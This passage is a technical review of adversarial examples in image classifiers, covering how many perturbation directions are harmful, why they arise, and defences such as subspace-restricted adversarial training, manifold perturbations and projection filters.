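In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many perpendicular directions are adversarial for one input. Their method, the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), looks for perpendicular perturbations within an ℓ2 budget that each raise the loss by a required amount, assuming that the loss changes linearly. A set of k perpendicular directions can be arranged so that each makes the same angle with the gradient, with a cosine of 1/√k. If a full step along the gradient raises the loss by five times the required amount, a full step along any of 25 such directions therefore raises it just enough. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they found many adversarial directions, and a large percentage also worked against a second model.

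GAAS can find many adversarial directions even when a classifier has a single underlying weakness, if the perturbation budget is large enough. For example, the output of a two-class linear classifier depends on only one direction, w, but GAAS could find 25 adversarial directions for it, each with a fifth of its length along w. A network that stopped responding to w would resist all 25.

The vectors may not have been perpendicular when the model received them. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) points out that Tramèr and colleagues clipped the perturbed images to valid pixel values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are black, with value 0. The changes (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) are perpendicular, but clipping turns the second into (0.1, 0), at 45 degrees to the first. MNIST digits have large black backgrounds, so clipping often changes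 the angles between vectors. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of vectors stayed perpendicular.

Their own method avoids both problems. For each image, it searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label and keeps all pixels valid. It then repeats the search, requiring each new perturbation to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. With a single flat boundary, the second search would fail, because every direction perpendicular to w runs parallel to the boundary. With ten classes and flat boundaries, at most nine boundaries separate an image's class from the others, so the searches should start failing after about nine directions.

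Paiton and colleagues tested 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, on a standard ResNet-50 and on one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They stopped after finding 50 adversarial directions for every image, so 50 is a lower limit on the number per image. The table gives each network's accuracy when the attacker may move only along the first, second, fifth or tenth direction found. Clean accuracy was 95.3% for the standard network and 90.8% for the adversarially trained one.

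| Network | ℓ2 budget | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 51.4% | 62.9% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Standard | 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.5 | 65.4% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 1 | 36.3% | 54.5% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 2 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 17.3% |

At a budget of 0.25, the tenth direction is almost as harmful to the standard network as the first. Adversarial training changes the number of harmful directions as well as the distance. At the training budget of 0.5, the first direction fools the adversarially trained network on 28% of the images and the tenth on only 4%, so the errors that remain within that budget lie in few directions. At a budget of 1.0, the tenth direction fools it on 19%. The number of harmful directions around an image therefore depends on the budget and is hard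 to interpret if the budget isn't given.

Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random combinations of the directions for each image and found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions. This suggests that the errors fill a continuous region rather than isolated spikes. However, they left out boundary points with invalid pixel values, which excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the standard network. The omitted points are probably farther away, so the true distances may grow faster than reported. The subspaces were smaller on MNIST, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of test images.

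*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower limit. If a network is linear around an image, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label is a multiple of the difference between two classes' score gradients. All such perturbations lie in the span of the score gradients, which has at most one dimension per class, or ten for CIFAR-10. The same limit applies to the gradient at each step of an attack.

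The argument is sound for a linear network, but the later directions in Paiton and colleagues' search show that a real network is nonlinear enough within a small perturbation budget for attacks to use other directions. The limit also doesn't apply to the usual ℓ∞ attacks, which step along the sign of the gradient. If the only available gradient is (3, 1), its sign is (1, 1), which is not a multiple of (3, 1).

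Liu and colleagues also measured rank by comparing the singular values of images before and after an attack. They used 1,000 images per setting, two attacks and several architectures. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They conclude that perturbations occupy a few dominant directions.

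The measurement apparently treats each colour channel as a matrix of pixel rows and columns, and the rank of such a matrix differs from the dimension of a perturbation subspace. Changing one pixel gives a perturbation matrix of rank one, but single-pixel changes at every position together span all 50,176 dimensions of a 224 × 224 channel. The result therefore shows how simple the pattern within each perturbation is, but not whether different perturbations share directions.

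### Across a whole dataset

A method that trains against one fixed set of directions can work only if those directions are harmful for most images. The best evidence that such directions exist comes from universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most of the images they are added to. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), they fool some leading classifiers on up to 93% of images, and some of these perturbations also work on quite different architectures.

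Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the reason in the geometry of the decision boundary. For many images, they computed the direction perpendicular to the nearby boundary and made these directions the columns of a matrix. For CaffeNet, an early photograph classifier, the matrix's singular values fell quickly, while those for random vectors fell slowly, which showed that the perpendicular directions had something in common. They hypothesised that one low-dimensional subspace contains many of these directions for the whole dataset. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports the same quick decay for a matrix of perturbations computed image by image.

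A quick decay in the singular values shows that images share directions, but the number of shared directions depends on where one cuts off the smaller values. The shared subspace may not contain a given image's most harmful direction. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that the boundary curves towards the images along many shared directions, so even a random step within the shared subspace tends to cross it.

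Adversarial training may weaken this sharing. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* tested how well a flat surface fits the boundary of each class. For an adversarially trained network, none of 81 boundaries reached an R² of 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit), and most values were near zero. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter. Both can be true, because they measured curvature near individual images, while the R² test covers a whole class. A boundary can be nearly flat around each image but be oriented differently from one image to the next. If so, directions learned from a standard network would fit an adversarially trained one badly, and a fixed perturbation subspace would become outdated during the training that uses it.

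Another way to choose directions for a dataset is to take them from the images alone, without using the classifier. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) set aside the roughly 620 principal components that account for 99% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images and confined PGD to the remaining 2,450 or so directions, in which natural images hardly vary. With about four times the ℓ∞ budget, this attack matched ordinary PGD, and it did far better than random noise of the same size.

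Pfrommer and colleagues rightly present this as a serious vulnerability, but the factor of four also shows that the low-variance directions are less harmful than average. For a random subspace of the same size, with 80% of all the directions, the ℓ∞ formula predicts a factor of only 1.25. The network was evidently more sensitive in the 620 directions in which the images vary most. Some of the difference may come from the attack, which has to stay within both the subspace and the budget. The network had also trained on images with added Gaussian noise, which may have made it less sensitive to faint, uninformative directions.

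The experiment provides less evidence about the data manifold. Pfrommer and colleagues use the 620 components to approximate the manifold and treat the rest as perpendicular to it. But the 620 components span a flat subspace, and a curved manifold inside it could have far fewer dimensions. A perturbation can therefore stay within the subspace and still leave the manifold.

### Where the directions come from

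Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the harmful directions are real patterns in the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the view that classifiers exploit patterns that predict the label but that a small change can disrupt. For example, a network might identify a class by a faint texture that people do not notice. If this is right, networks trained on similar data should share harmful directions, because they learn the same patterns, and perturbations should carry usable information about classes. Ilyas and colleagues confirmed the second prediction by training a network on images whose new labels matched only their adversarial perturbations. The network still classified ordinary test images well above chance.

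The low-variance attack is harder to explain on this view but does not refute it. Pfrommer and colleagues say the directions they attacked contribute nothing to classification accuracy, so a network would have no reason to rely on them. But those directions could still be predictive, because a network can often do without a predictive pattern if other patterns carry the same information.

Stevinson and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with fewer dimensions than features must represent some features by directions that are not perpendicular, so those features interfere. For example, suppose a layer with two dimensions represents four classes by the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). An image with 0.6 units of evidence for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2 gets those values as its scores, and the network predicts class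 1. If an attacker adds 0.2 units of evidence for class 3, whose direction is opposite to that of class 1, the score of class 1 falls to 0.4 and the network predicts class 2, although the image still has the most evidence for class 1.

This account predicts the attack itself. For a linear layer with input weights W, the most effective ℓ2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to

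Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. In small networks built for the purpose, the cosine between this prediction and the perturbation that PGD found was 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When features in the training data were uncorrelated, networks with different random seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. Strong correlations made every network arrange the features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. This result partly connects the two explanations, because correlations in the data affect how a network arranges features, and that arrangement determines which directions are harmful.

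The evidence is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They compared a perturbation's effect on the scores of the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from interference in the last layer. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. In networks without a narrow layer, strong weight decay restored the effect by making features occupy fewer dimensions. At ordinary widths, interference between classes in the last layer appears to explain little, although earlier layers may hold many more features than dimensions. They therefore claim that interference is sufficient for vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

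Some explanations of adversarial examples rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces rather than on special properties of the data or features. In a cube with very many dimensions, if a region fills less than half the volume, most of its points lie close to its edge. If the images of a class were spread fairly evenly over such a cube, most of them would therefore be close to a misclassified point, whatever the classifier. This implies that larger images are easier to attack, but it gives no reason to expect only a few harmful directions.

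Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the prediction with 192 networks. They shrank the same images to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change fell from the smallest size to the largest by about 6-fold on food photographs and more than 20-fold on pictures from ten image generators, where the task was to identify the generator.

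The perturbation needed to cause an error became smaller per pixel, but its total ℓ2 length grew because the attacker had 39 times as many values to change. On the food photographs, the total length rose from about 2.0 to 5.2.

The prediction about size was correct, even though the theorem behind it does not apply to these images. The theorem assumes that the images are evenly spread, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the images are far from evenly spread. They leave open whether geometry or the networks' architecture is responsible.

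One of the tested architectures resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before classifying it. On food photographs, the change per value that fooled its undefended version still fell 6.5-fold as the original images got larger. An attacker who changes a 64 × 64 image before it is enlarged can make only coarse changes to the resized image, and these lie in a 12,288-dimensional subspace of the 150,528-dimensional input. Part of the apparent effect of image size may therefore come from how many directions the attacker can use, though the larger photographs also contain more detail.

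## Training against perturbations confined to a subspace

If attacks rely mostly on a few directions in image space, adversarial training could search only those directions. It would then solve

min over w of E [ max over δ in B(x, ε) ∩ S of L(x + δ, y; w) ],

where S is the perturbation subspace and, unlike in Sub-AT, the weights w are unrestricted. S may be the same for all images, or it may differ between images and change as the weights change.

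### What the restriction gains and loses

Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis of the d-dimensional subspace S. Every permitted perturbation is then δ = Uc, so the attack only has to find the d coordinates in c. An ℓ2 budget limits c to ‖c‖₂ ≤ ε. An ℓ∞ budget is harder to enforce, because clipping can move a perturbation out of S. For example, suppose S is the line through the origin and (0.6, 0.8), and the budget is 0.7. Clipping the perturbation (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.6, 0.7), which is off the line, so the attack has to scale the whole perturbation down to (0.525, 0.7) instead.

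A PGD step that searches fewer coordinates still takes at least as much computation. The gradient with respect to c is Uᵀ∇ₓL, so the program runs a full backward pass to the pixels and then discards most of the result. Training becomes faster only if the search needs fewer steps or the method avoids pixel gradients. Black-box attacks can benefit more because they have no gradient and must query the network repeatedly. Liu and colleagues restricted the random vectors in such attacks to a low-rank subspace and report that this made the attacks more effective and more efficient.

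The other argument for the restriction is that it concentrates training on the most harmful directions, but it also leaves the directions outside S unprotected. The worst loss within S is at most the worst loss within the whole budget, so a network can do well on the restricted objective and still be easy to attack.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how much this matters. Let the ℓ2 budget be 1 and let S be the first axis. The worst perturbation in the full space lowers the score by the length of the weight vector, while the worst one in S lowers it by the size of the first weight. Suppose training shrinks the first weight to 1 and leaves the second unchanged:

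| Weights before | Weights after | Worst damage in S | Worst damage in the full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 → 1 | 4.12 → 1.41 |
| (3, 4) | (1, 4) | 3 → 1 | 5 → 4.12 |

The two trained classifiers look equally robust to an attack confined to S, but against an attack in the full space, the first has improved greatly and the second hardly at all. The difference depends on s, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in S, which is 94% for (4, 1) and 36% for (3, 4). Even if training removed all sensitivity within S, a full-space attack would still do a fraction √(1 − s) of the original damage.

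A subspace can therefore be large enough for an attack but too small for a defence. If S contains 50% of the gradient's squared length, an attacker confined to S can do 71% of the full damage, but perturbations outside S can do just as much to a network that is unaffected by perturbations within it. Cutting the worst damage to a tenth requires S to contain 99% of the squared length.

The calculation also assumes that the second weight stays the same. A network that can no longer rely on one feature may rely more on another. If the weights went from (4, 1) to (1, 4), the worst damage in S would fall from 4 to 1, but the worst damage in the full space would still be 4.12. Training may have to recompute S as the weights change, and the extra computation reduces any saving from the smaller search.

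### Directions from the network's ReLUs

Johnson and Rim recompute the directions for every image in every forward pass. Their method applies to networks whose layers multiply their input by a weight matrix, add a constant vector, and apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative entry with zero.

They begin by writing the ReLU as part of a reflection. Suppose the values before the ReLU are z = (2, −1, −2). Taking absolute values gives |z| = (2, 1, 2), which has the same length, so a single mirror reflection turns z into |z|. The mirror is perpendicular to the unit vector v that points along z − |z|, which here is (0, −1, −2)/√5. Mathematicians call this a Householder reflection. The ReLU's output is halfway between z and |z|, so

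ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 = z − v(v·z) = (I − vvᵀ)z.

In the example, v·z is √5 and v(v·z) is (0, −1, −2). Subtracting this from z gives (2, 0, 0), as it should.

The next step is to substitute this expression for every ReLU. Leaving out the constants, a network with two ReLU layers computes

W₃(I − v₂v₂ᵀ)W₂(I − v₁v₁ᵀ)W₁x,

where W₁ to W₃ are its weight matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

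W₃W₂W₁x − W₃W₂v₁(v₁ᵀW₁x) − W₃v₂(v₂ᵀW₂W₁x) + W₃v₂(v₂ᵀW₂v₁)(v₁ᵀW₁x).

The first term is the network without its ReLUs, and its matrix is the same for every image. The other three terms form the low-rank correction. With v₁ and v₂ fixed, they depend on the image only through v₁ᵀW₁x and v₂ᵀW₂W₁x, which are the dot products of x with W₁ᵀv₁ and W₁ᵀW₂ᵀv₂. These two directions in image space form the input basis. The correction always adds a combination of W₃W₂v₁ and W₃v₂ to the scores, and these two vectors form the output basis. With m ReLU layers, the number of terms grows to 2ᵐ, but each basis has only m directions.

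The expression is exact at the image itself but only approximate nearby, because v depends on z. If z moves to (2, −0.8, −2.1), the ReLU still gives (2, 0, 0), but the old v gives (2, 0.2, −0.1) because it blocks only one combination of the two negative entries instead of blocking each separately. Johnson and Rim expect the approximation to fail when perturbations are large, but in this example the error is as large as the movement, however small the movement is. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the directions are useful in practice.

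### A penalty on output directions

Johnson and Rim first propose a training objective that perturbs the image along the directions that the correction amplifies most and penalises any change in the prediction. Computing those directions exactly would require summing all 2ᵐ terms, so they instead implement a penalty that does not perturb the image.

For each ReLU layer ℓ, the program takes ReLU(z) − z, the amount that the ReLU added, and passes it through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. The result, φ_ℓ, is one of the output directions. Training then minimises

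L(f(x), y) + λ Σ L(f(x) + γφ_ℓ, ŷ),

where f(x) is the vector of scores, ŷ is the network's own prediction for the unmodified image, and γ is a random number between −1 and 1. At each update, the program sets λ so that the weighted penalty is 1% of the ordinary loss.

Suppose a network with two classes gives the scores (5, 2), and one of its output directions is φ = (−4, 3). Adding γφ with γ = 0.5 changes the scores to (3, 3.5), so the network now predicts the second class. The cross-entropy for the first class rises from 0.05 to 0.97. Training can reduce the loss under this perturbation by making φ shorter or by widening the first class's lead in the original scores.

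The implemented penalty therefore acts on directions in the space of scores, which has ten dimensions for MNIST. It uses no adversarial images or perturbation budget. Johnson and Rim expect it to protect the input directions as well, because the input and output bases belong to the same correction, which they assume matters much more than the linear term. The output directions they display were two orders of magnitude shorter after training.

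Short output directions do not guarantee robustness. If every ReLU received only positive values, every φ would be zero and have no effect on the scores. The network would then be linear near the image, and the arithmetic that makes linear classifiers vulnerable would still apply, but the penalty would not measure this vulnerability.

### Tests of the Householder method on MNIST

Johnson and Rim tested the method on a small convolutional network for MNIST. The expansion does not apply directly to the network's two pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Johnson and Rim therefore rewrote each pooling layer using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), which leaves the network's output unchanged but adds two ReLU layers per pooling layer. The resulting network has seven ReLU layers, and so seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space.

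Johnson and Rim set the ℓ2 budget relative to the image's length, so ε = 0.1 allows a perturbation a tenth of that length, or about 0.92 for a typical digit. At this budget, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of the test images against the undefended network. When Johnson and Rim removed the components along the seven input directions from these perturbations, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions instead lowered it only to 25.42%.

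The seven directions clearly matter to the perturbations AutoAttack found. But seven random directions contain less than 1% of a typical perturbation's squared length, and removing those random directions still undid about one success in eleven, so many of the perturbations must have only just crossed the boundary. The test also does not measure how well an attack would work if it avoided the original seven directions from the start and used the whole perturbation budget on the other 777.

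Another test moved each image along one input direction at a time. With steps of up to 0.3 times the image's length, this succeeded on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. Steps within the budget of 0.1 succeeded on only 1.08%. No single direction does nearly as much harm as AutoAttack with the same budget, although combinations of the seven directions might do more.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack after training. The two PGD networks were trained with 3 and 40 attack steps per update, both at a relative budget of 0.075.

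| Relative ℓ2 budget | Undefended | Householder | PGD-3 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The Householder method matches 40-step training only up to a budget of 0.012. Attacks that small barely affect even the undefended network, which scores 99.10%, 0.10 points below the Householder network. At a budget of 0.150, the method trails 40-step training by 15.7 points, but it still raises accuracy by 43 points over the undefended network, compared with 58 for 40-step training.

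The gap is wider under ℓ∞ attacks, reaching 35 points at a budget of 0.150. Johnson and Rim point out that this budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 4.2, about three times what the relative ℓ2 budget of 0.150 allows.

An epoch takes 12.7 seconds with the Householder penalty, about as long as training with 2.8 PGD steps per update. PGD training takes 110.5 seconds per epoch with 40 steps and about 13.4 with three. Three-step PGD is therefore the fairer comparison, and it is more robust than the penalty at every tested budget from 0.025 upwards. The times exclude selecting the best of 25 random starts by validation accuracy.

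Johnson and Rim's main claim is that a network can gain robustness without any gradient with respect to its input, and their results support this for MNIST. The results do not show that the method uses computing time better than a few PGD steps do, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that it works on larger images.

### Perturbation sets learned from examples

A defender who knows what kinds of change to expect can learn the set of permitted perturbations from examples. This set is usually curved rather than a flat subspace. A generator network turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a changed image, and the attack searches over latent vectors instead of pixels.

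Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a conditional variational autoencoder on pairs of CIFAR-10 images. Each pair consists of an original and a version altered by one of twelve corruptions, such as fog, blur or JPEG compression. An encoder network summarises each pair in a latent vector of about 500 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the altered image from the original and this vector. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and keeps the latent vectors close to a normal distribution.

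The perturbation set of an image contains every image the decoder can produce from it using a latent vector of norm at most ε. This bound does not directly limit the change in pixels. Adversarial training runs PGD on the latent vector, so each step's gradient passes through both the classifier and the decoder. The classifier then trains on the decoded image.

Wong and Kolter proved that a well-trained autoencoder gives a set that contains a close approximation of each altered image. The proof does not limit what else is in the set, so the set may include changes that never occur in reality. They argue that for adversarial training, a set that is too large is generally better than one that is too small.

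The table gives accuracy under attacks that search the learned set. A latent budget of 3.9 covers half of the encoded corruptions, and a budget of 10.2 covers three quarters.

| Training | Budget 3.9 | Budget 10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On adversarial samples from the learned set | 66.1% | 55.6% |
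| On ℓ∞ perturbations of the pixels | 50.7% | 23.6% |

At the smaller budget, random samples provide nearly all of the benefit and searching for the worst ones adds less than three points, while at the larger budget the search adds twelve. The last row comes from a published network with a different training recipe, but it suggests that training in pixel space can partly protect against natural corruptions.

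Wong and Kolter do not report testing the networks they trained this way against ordinary ℓp attacks. Their results therefore show robustness only to learned corruptions, and they warn that robustness to one kind of perturbation need not carry over to another. They also tried to learn ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 0.3 on MNIST. This required special tuning even with as many latent dimensions as pixels, probably because pixel noise has no simple structure for the autoencoder to learn.

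### Perturbations along the data manifold

The autoencoder of Wong and Kolter generates changes to an image. Other methods use a generator of whole images as an approximation of the data manifold and search for errors along it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class. The encoder converts an image x into a latent vector z, and training solves

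min over w of E [ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(dec(z + ζ), y; w) ],

where ζ is a perturbation of the latent vector and dec is the decoder. Separate decoders are necessary because moving along a manifold shared by all classes could turn a 5 into a real 6, and a classifier that answered "6" would then be right.

The perturbed images show visible changes, such as a digit 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar, rather than the faint noise of ordinary adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues also examined ordinary adversarial examples on a synthetic dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts, whose manifold they knew exactly. The point on the manifold nearest to an adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the perturbations were almost perpendicular to the manifold.

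In terms of the linear example, this is close to the worst case for a defence, because the perturbations that an ordinary attack finds lie almost entirely outside the directions used in training. Training along the manifold made networks more accurate on unseen images but barely changed the success rate of ordinary ℓ∞ attacks. Only networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples became much more robust to them. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary mistakes on plausible images, so learning to avoid them improves generalisation.

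Most of these experiments used letters, digits and small pictures of clothing. A decoder for photographs would be less accurate, so a failure on photographs could be due to a poor approximation of the manifold. To rule this out, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, trained the image generator StyleGAN on the training portion of a set of 76,680 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. They then replaced every photograph in the set with the most similar image that StyleGAN could produce, so all the images lay exactly on the generator's manifold.

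They trained ResNet-50 networks on these images with perturbations of the pixels, the latent vectors, or both. The combined method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the two worst-case losses:

min over w of E [ max over δ of L(G(z) + δ, y; w) + max over ζ of L(G(z + ζ), y; w) ].

G is the generator, δ is a pixel perturbation with ℓ∞ norm at most 4/255, and ζ is a latent perturbation that changes each coordinate by at most 0.02. The table shows accuracy under 50-step PGD in pixel space and in latent space.

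| Perturbations in training | Attack on pixels | Attack on latent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixels | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent vectors | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training on latent perturbations alone gave almost no protection against the full-space attack even with an exact manifold, so an inaccurate manifold cannot explain the failure. The same network still classified 21.68% of images correctly under FGSM, a weaker attack, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness. Training on pixel perturbations gave little protection against latent attacks, so neither kind of training can replace the other.

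The combined method was about one percentage point less accurate under the pixel attack than standard adversarial training, but it did better under some attacks that neither method had trained on. Accuracy rose from 19.8% to 31.8% under artificial fog and from 42.0% to 51.4% under an ℓ2 attack. On the original photographs, which need not lie on the manifold, accuracy under the pixel attack fell further, from 37.3% to 34.6%.

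This broader protection requires more computation because the combined method runs a five-step search in pixel space and another through StyleGAN for each batch. The manifold search is useful here as an addition to the full search, so it does not serve the original aim of reducing computation.

The survey *Adversarial Training* by Zhao and colleagues lists other generators that researchers have used similarly. Poursaeed and colleagues perturbed StyleGAN's latent vectors at low, medium and high levels of variation. Mao and colleagues encoded images as discrete codes and looked for the worst perturbations of the reconstructions.

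### Perturbing hidden features

A classifier's hidden layers offer another place to apply perturbations, without training a separate generator. Split the network into an early part g and a later part h, so that the scores are h(g(x)). Training can then look for a harmful change ρ to the features g(x) and minimise

L(h(g(x) + ρ), y).

A backward pass to the pixels also computes the gradient at each hidden layer, so one pass provides perturbations for several layers.

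The space of features can be larger than the space of images. The first layer of PreActResNet-18 turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image into 64 channels of 32 × 32, or 65,536 values. Many changes to those values correspond to no possible image. Perturbing features instead of pixels therefore changes which errors are searched for during training, but does not necessarily make the search space smaller.

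A budget for features also differs from a budget for pixels because the network can rescale its features. Suppose g multiplies a single input by 1 to produce a feature, and h multiplies that feature by 4 to produce a score. A change of 1 to either the input or the feature moves the score by 4. If training changes g to multiply by 4 and h to multiply by 1, a change of 1 to the feature moves the score by only 1, but a change of 1 to the input still moves it by 4. The network appears more robust in feature space although it computes the same function. Normalisation layers can limit this rescaling, but a feature budget protects against pixel changes only if something also controls how strongly the early layers amplify them.

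*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues resisted attacks on their input, but their hidden layers were still highly vulnerable. Its method, latent adversarial training, starts with networks that already have this pixel-space robustness and trains them against perturbations of a hidden layer. The paper reports higher robust accuracy for the whole network on five image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Because this gain comes on top of full-space training, it does not show that feature perturbations alone would be enough.

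*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) applies the idea to single-step training. It perturbs features to counter the loss of local linearity that accompanies catastrophic overfitting, without slowing training. It also derives a connection between these perturbations and the adversarial loss on images, which is a reason to expect the method to protect against pixel attacks. It reports much better results on several benchmarks than other accelerated methods of the time. The paper leaves multi-step training for future work.

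*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains only a small classifier on top of fixed features from existing diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It uses neither a perturbation subspace nor full adversarial training. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the resulting classifiers gained some robustness with little computation, but they were less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on both clean and attacked images.

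## Projecting images or features onto a learned subspace

A subspace can also be used to remove perturbations instead of training against them. Natural images, and the features a network computes from them, vary mostly in a limited number of directions. A projection defence keeps the components along those directions and discards the rest, including any part of a perturbation that lies outside them. This subspace is in image or feature space and restricts what the classifier receives, whereas Sub-AT restricts how the weights change.

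Let μ be the average training image and let the columns of V be the directions to keep, usually the leading principal components. The classifier then receives

x̂ = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ)

instead of x. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes x̂ by VVᵀδ, the part of δ inside the kept subspace.

Suppose an image has only two values, μ is zero, and V keeps the first value. The classifier gives the correct label if the two values add up to more than 0.5. For the image (0.6, 0.2), the sums are:

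| Perturbation | Sum without projection | Sum with projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| (0, −0.4) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (−0.2, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The projection removes the perturbation (0, −0.4), which would have fooled the classifier. It leaves the smaller perturbation (−0.2, 0) unchanged, and this one now fools the classifier because discarding the second value has already reduced the sum. Retraining on projected images could widen the margin again, but the projection would still not remove any perturbation along the first axis.

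The projection does not hinder a gradient attack either. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by VVᵀ, so the attack stays in the kept subspace. By the 1/√s rule from earlier, if the projection keeps 80% of the gradient's squared length, the distance to a linear classifier's nearest error grows by a factor of only 1.12. Discarding low-variance directions may leave that share high, since attacks confined to those directions needed about four times the usual budget on CIFAR-10.

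### Filtering the input image

In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) projected the training images onto their leading principal components, trained a classifier on the result, and applied the same projection to every test image. A network's first layer could learn such a projection, but ordinary training does not encourage this. They also showed that, for a linear support vector machine, an invertible linear transformation of the data has the same effect as changing the penalty on the classifier's weights.

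Bhagoji and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST and sensor recordings of human activities. They report that white-box attackers who knew about the defence had to change the input up to five times as much, though their overall summary gives a twofold increase in the resources required. Clean accuracy usually fell by 0.5 to 2 points. They acknowledged that the attacks still succeeded too often in some cases, and suggested adding adversarial training.

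Other researchers used principal components to detect adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detection schemes, three of which looked for statistical signs in the principal components of images or network parameters. They wrote a new attack loss for each scheme so that the attack had to fool both the classifier and the detector. All ten schemes failed: five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

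Another detector, a separate neural network, shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. It caught 98% of adversarial MNIST digits from an attack that did not account for it. When Carlini and Wagner included it in the attack, the attack succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than for the undefended network. They also warned against relying on MNIST, where defences can look better than they do on CIFAR-10.

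*Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel, 2018) uses many small subspaces to try to preserve more detail. Its filter, D3, divides a photograph into overlapping patches and rebuilds each from a few entries in a dictionary of clean patches. With four entries per patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and ignoring the overlap, an attacker can locally use only 4 of every 256 directions. By the formula for random subspaces, the nearest error would then be eight times further away. But D3 chooses entries that preserve the information the classifier uses, so they probably contain more of the classifier's gradient than random directions would.

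With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy was about 64% against attackers who knew the network's weights but not the filter. The perturbations' ℓ2 norm was 6% of the image's. Choosing dictionary entries is not differentiable, so for a white-box test Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the gradient at the filtered image and applied it to the original, which reduced accuracy to 13.0%. Choosing the entries partly at random raised accuracy to 34.4%, but that figure may be too high because an attacker could average the gradient over many random choices.

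### Sparse principal components

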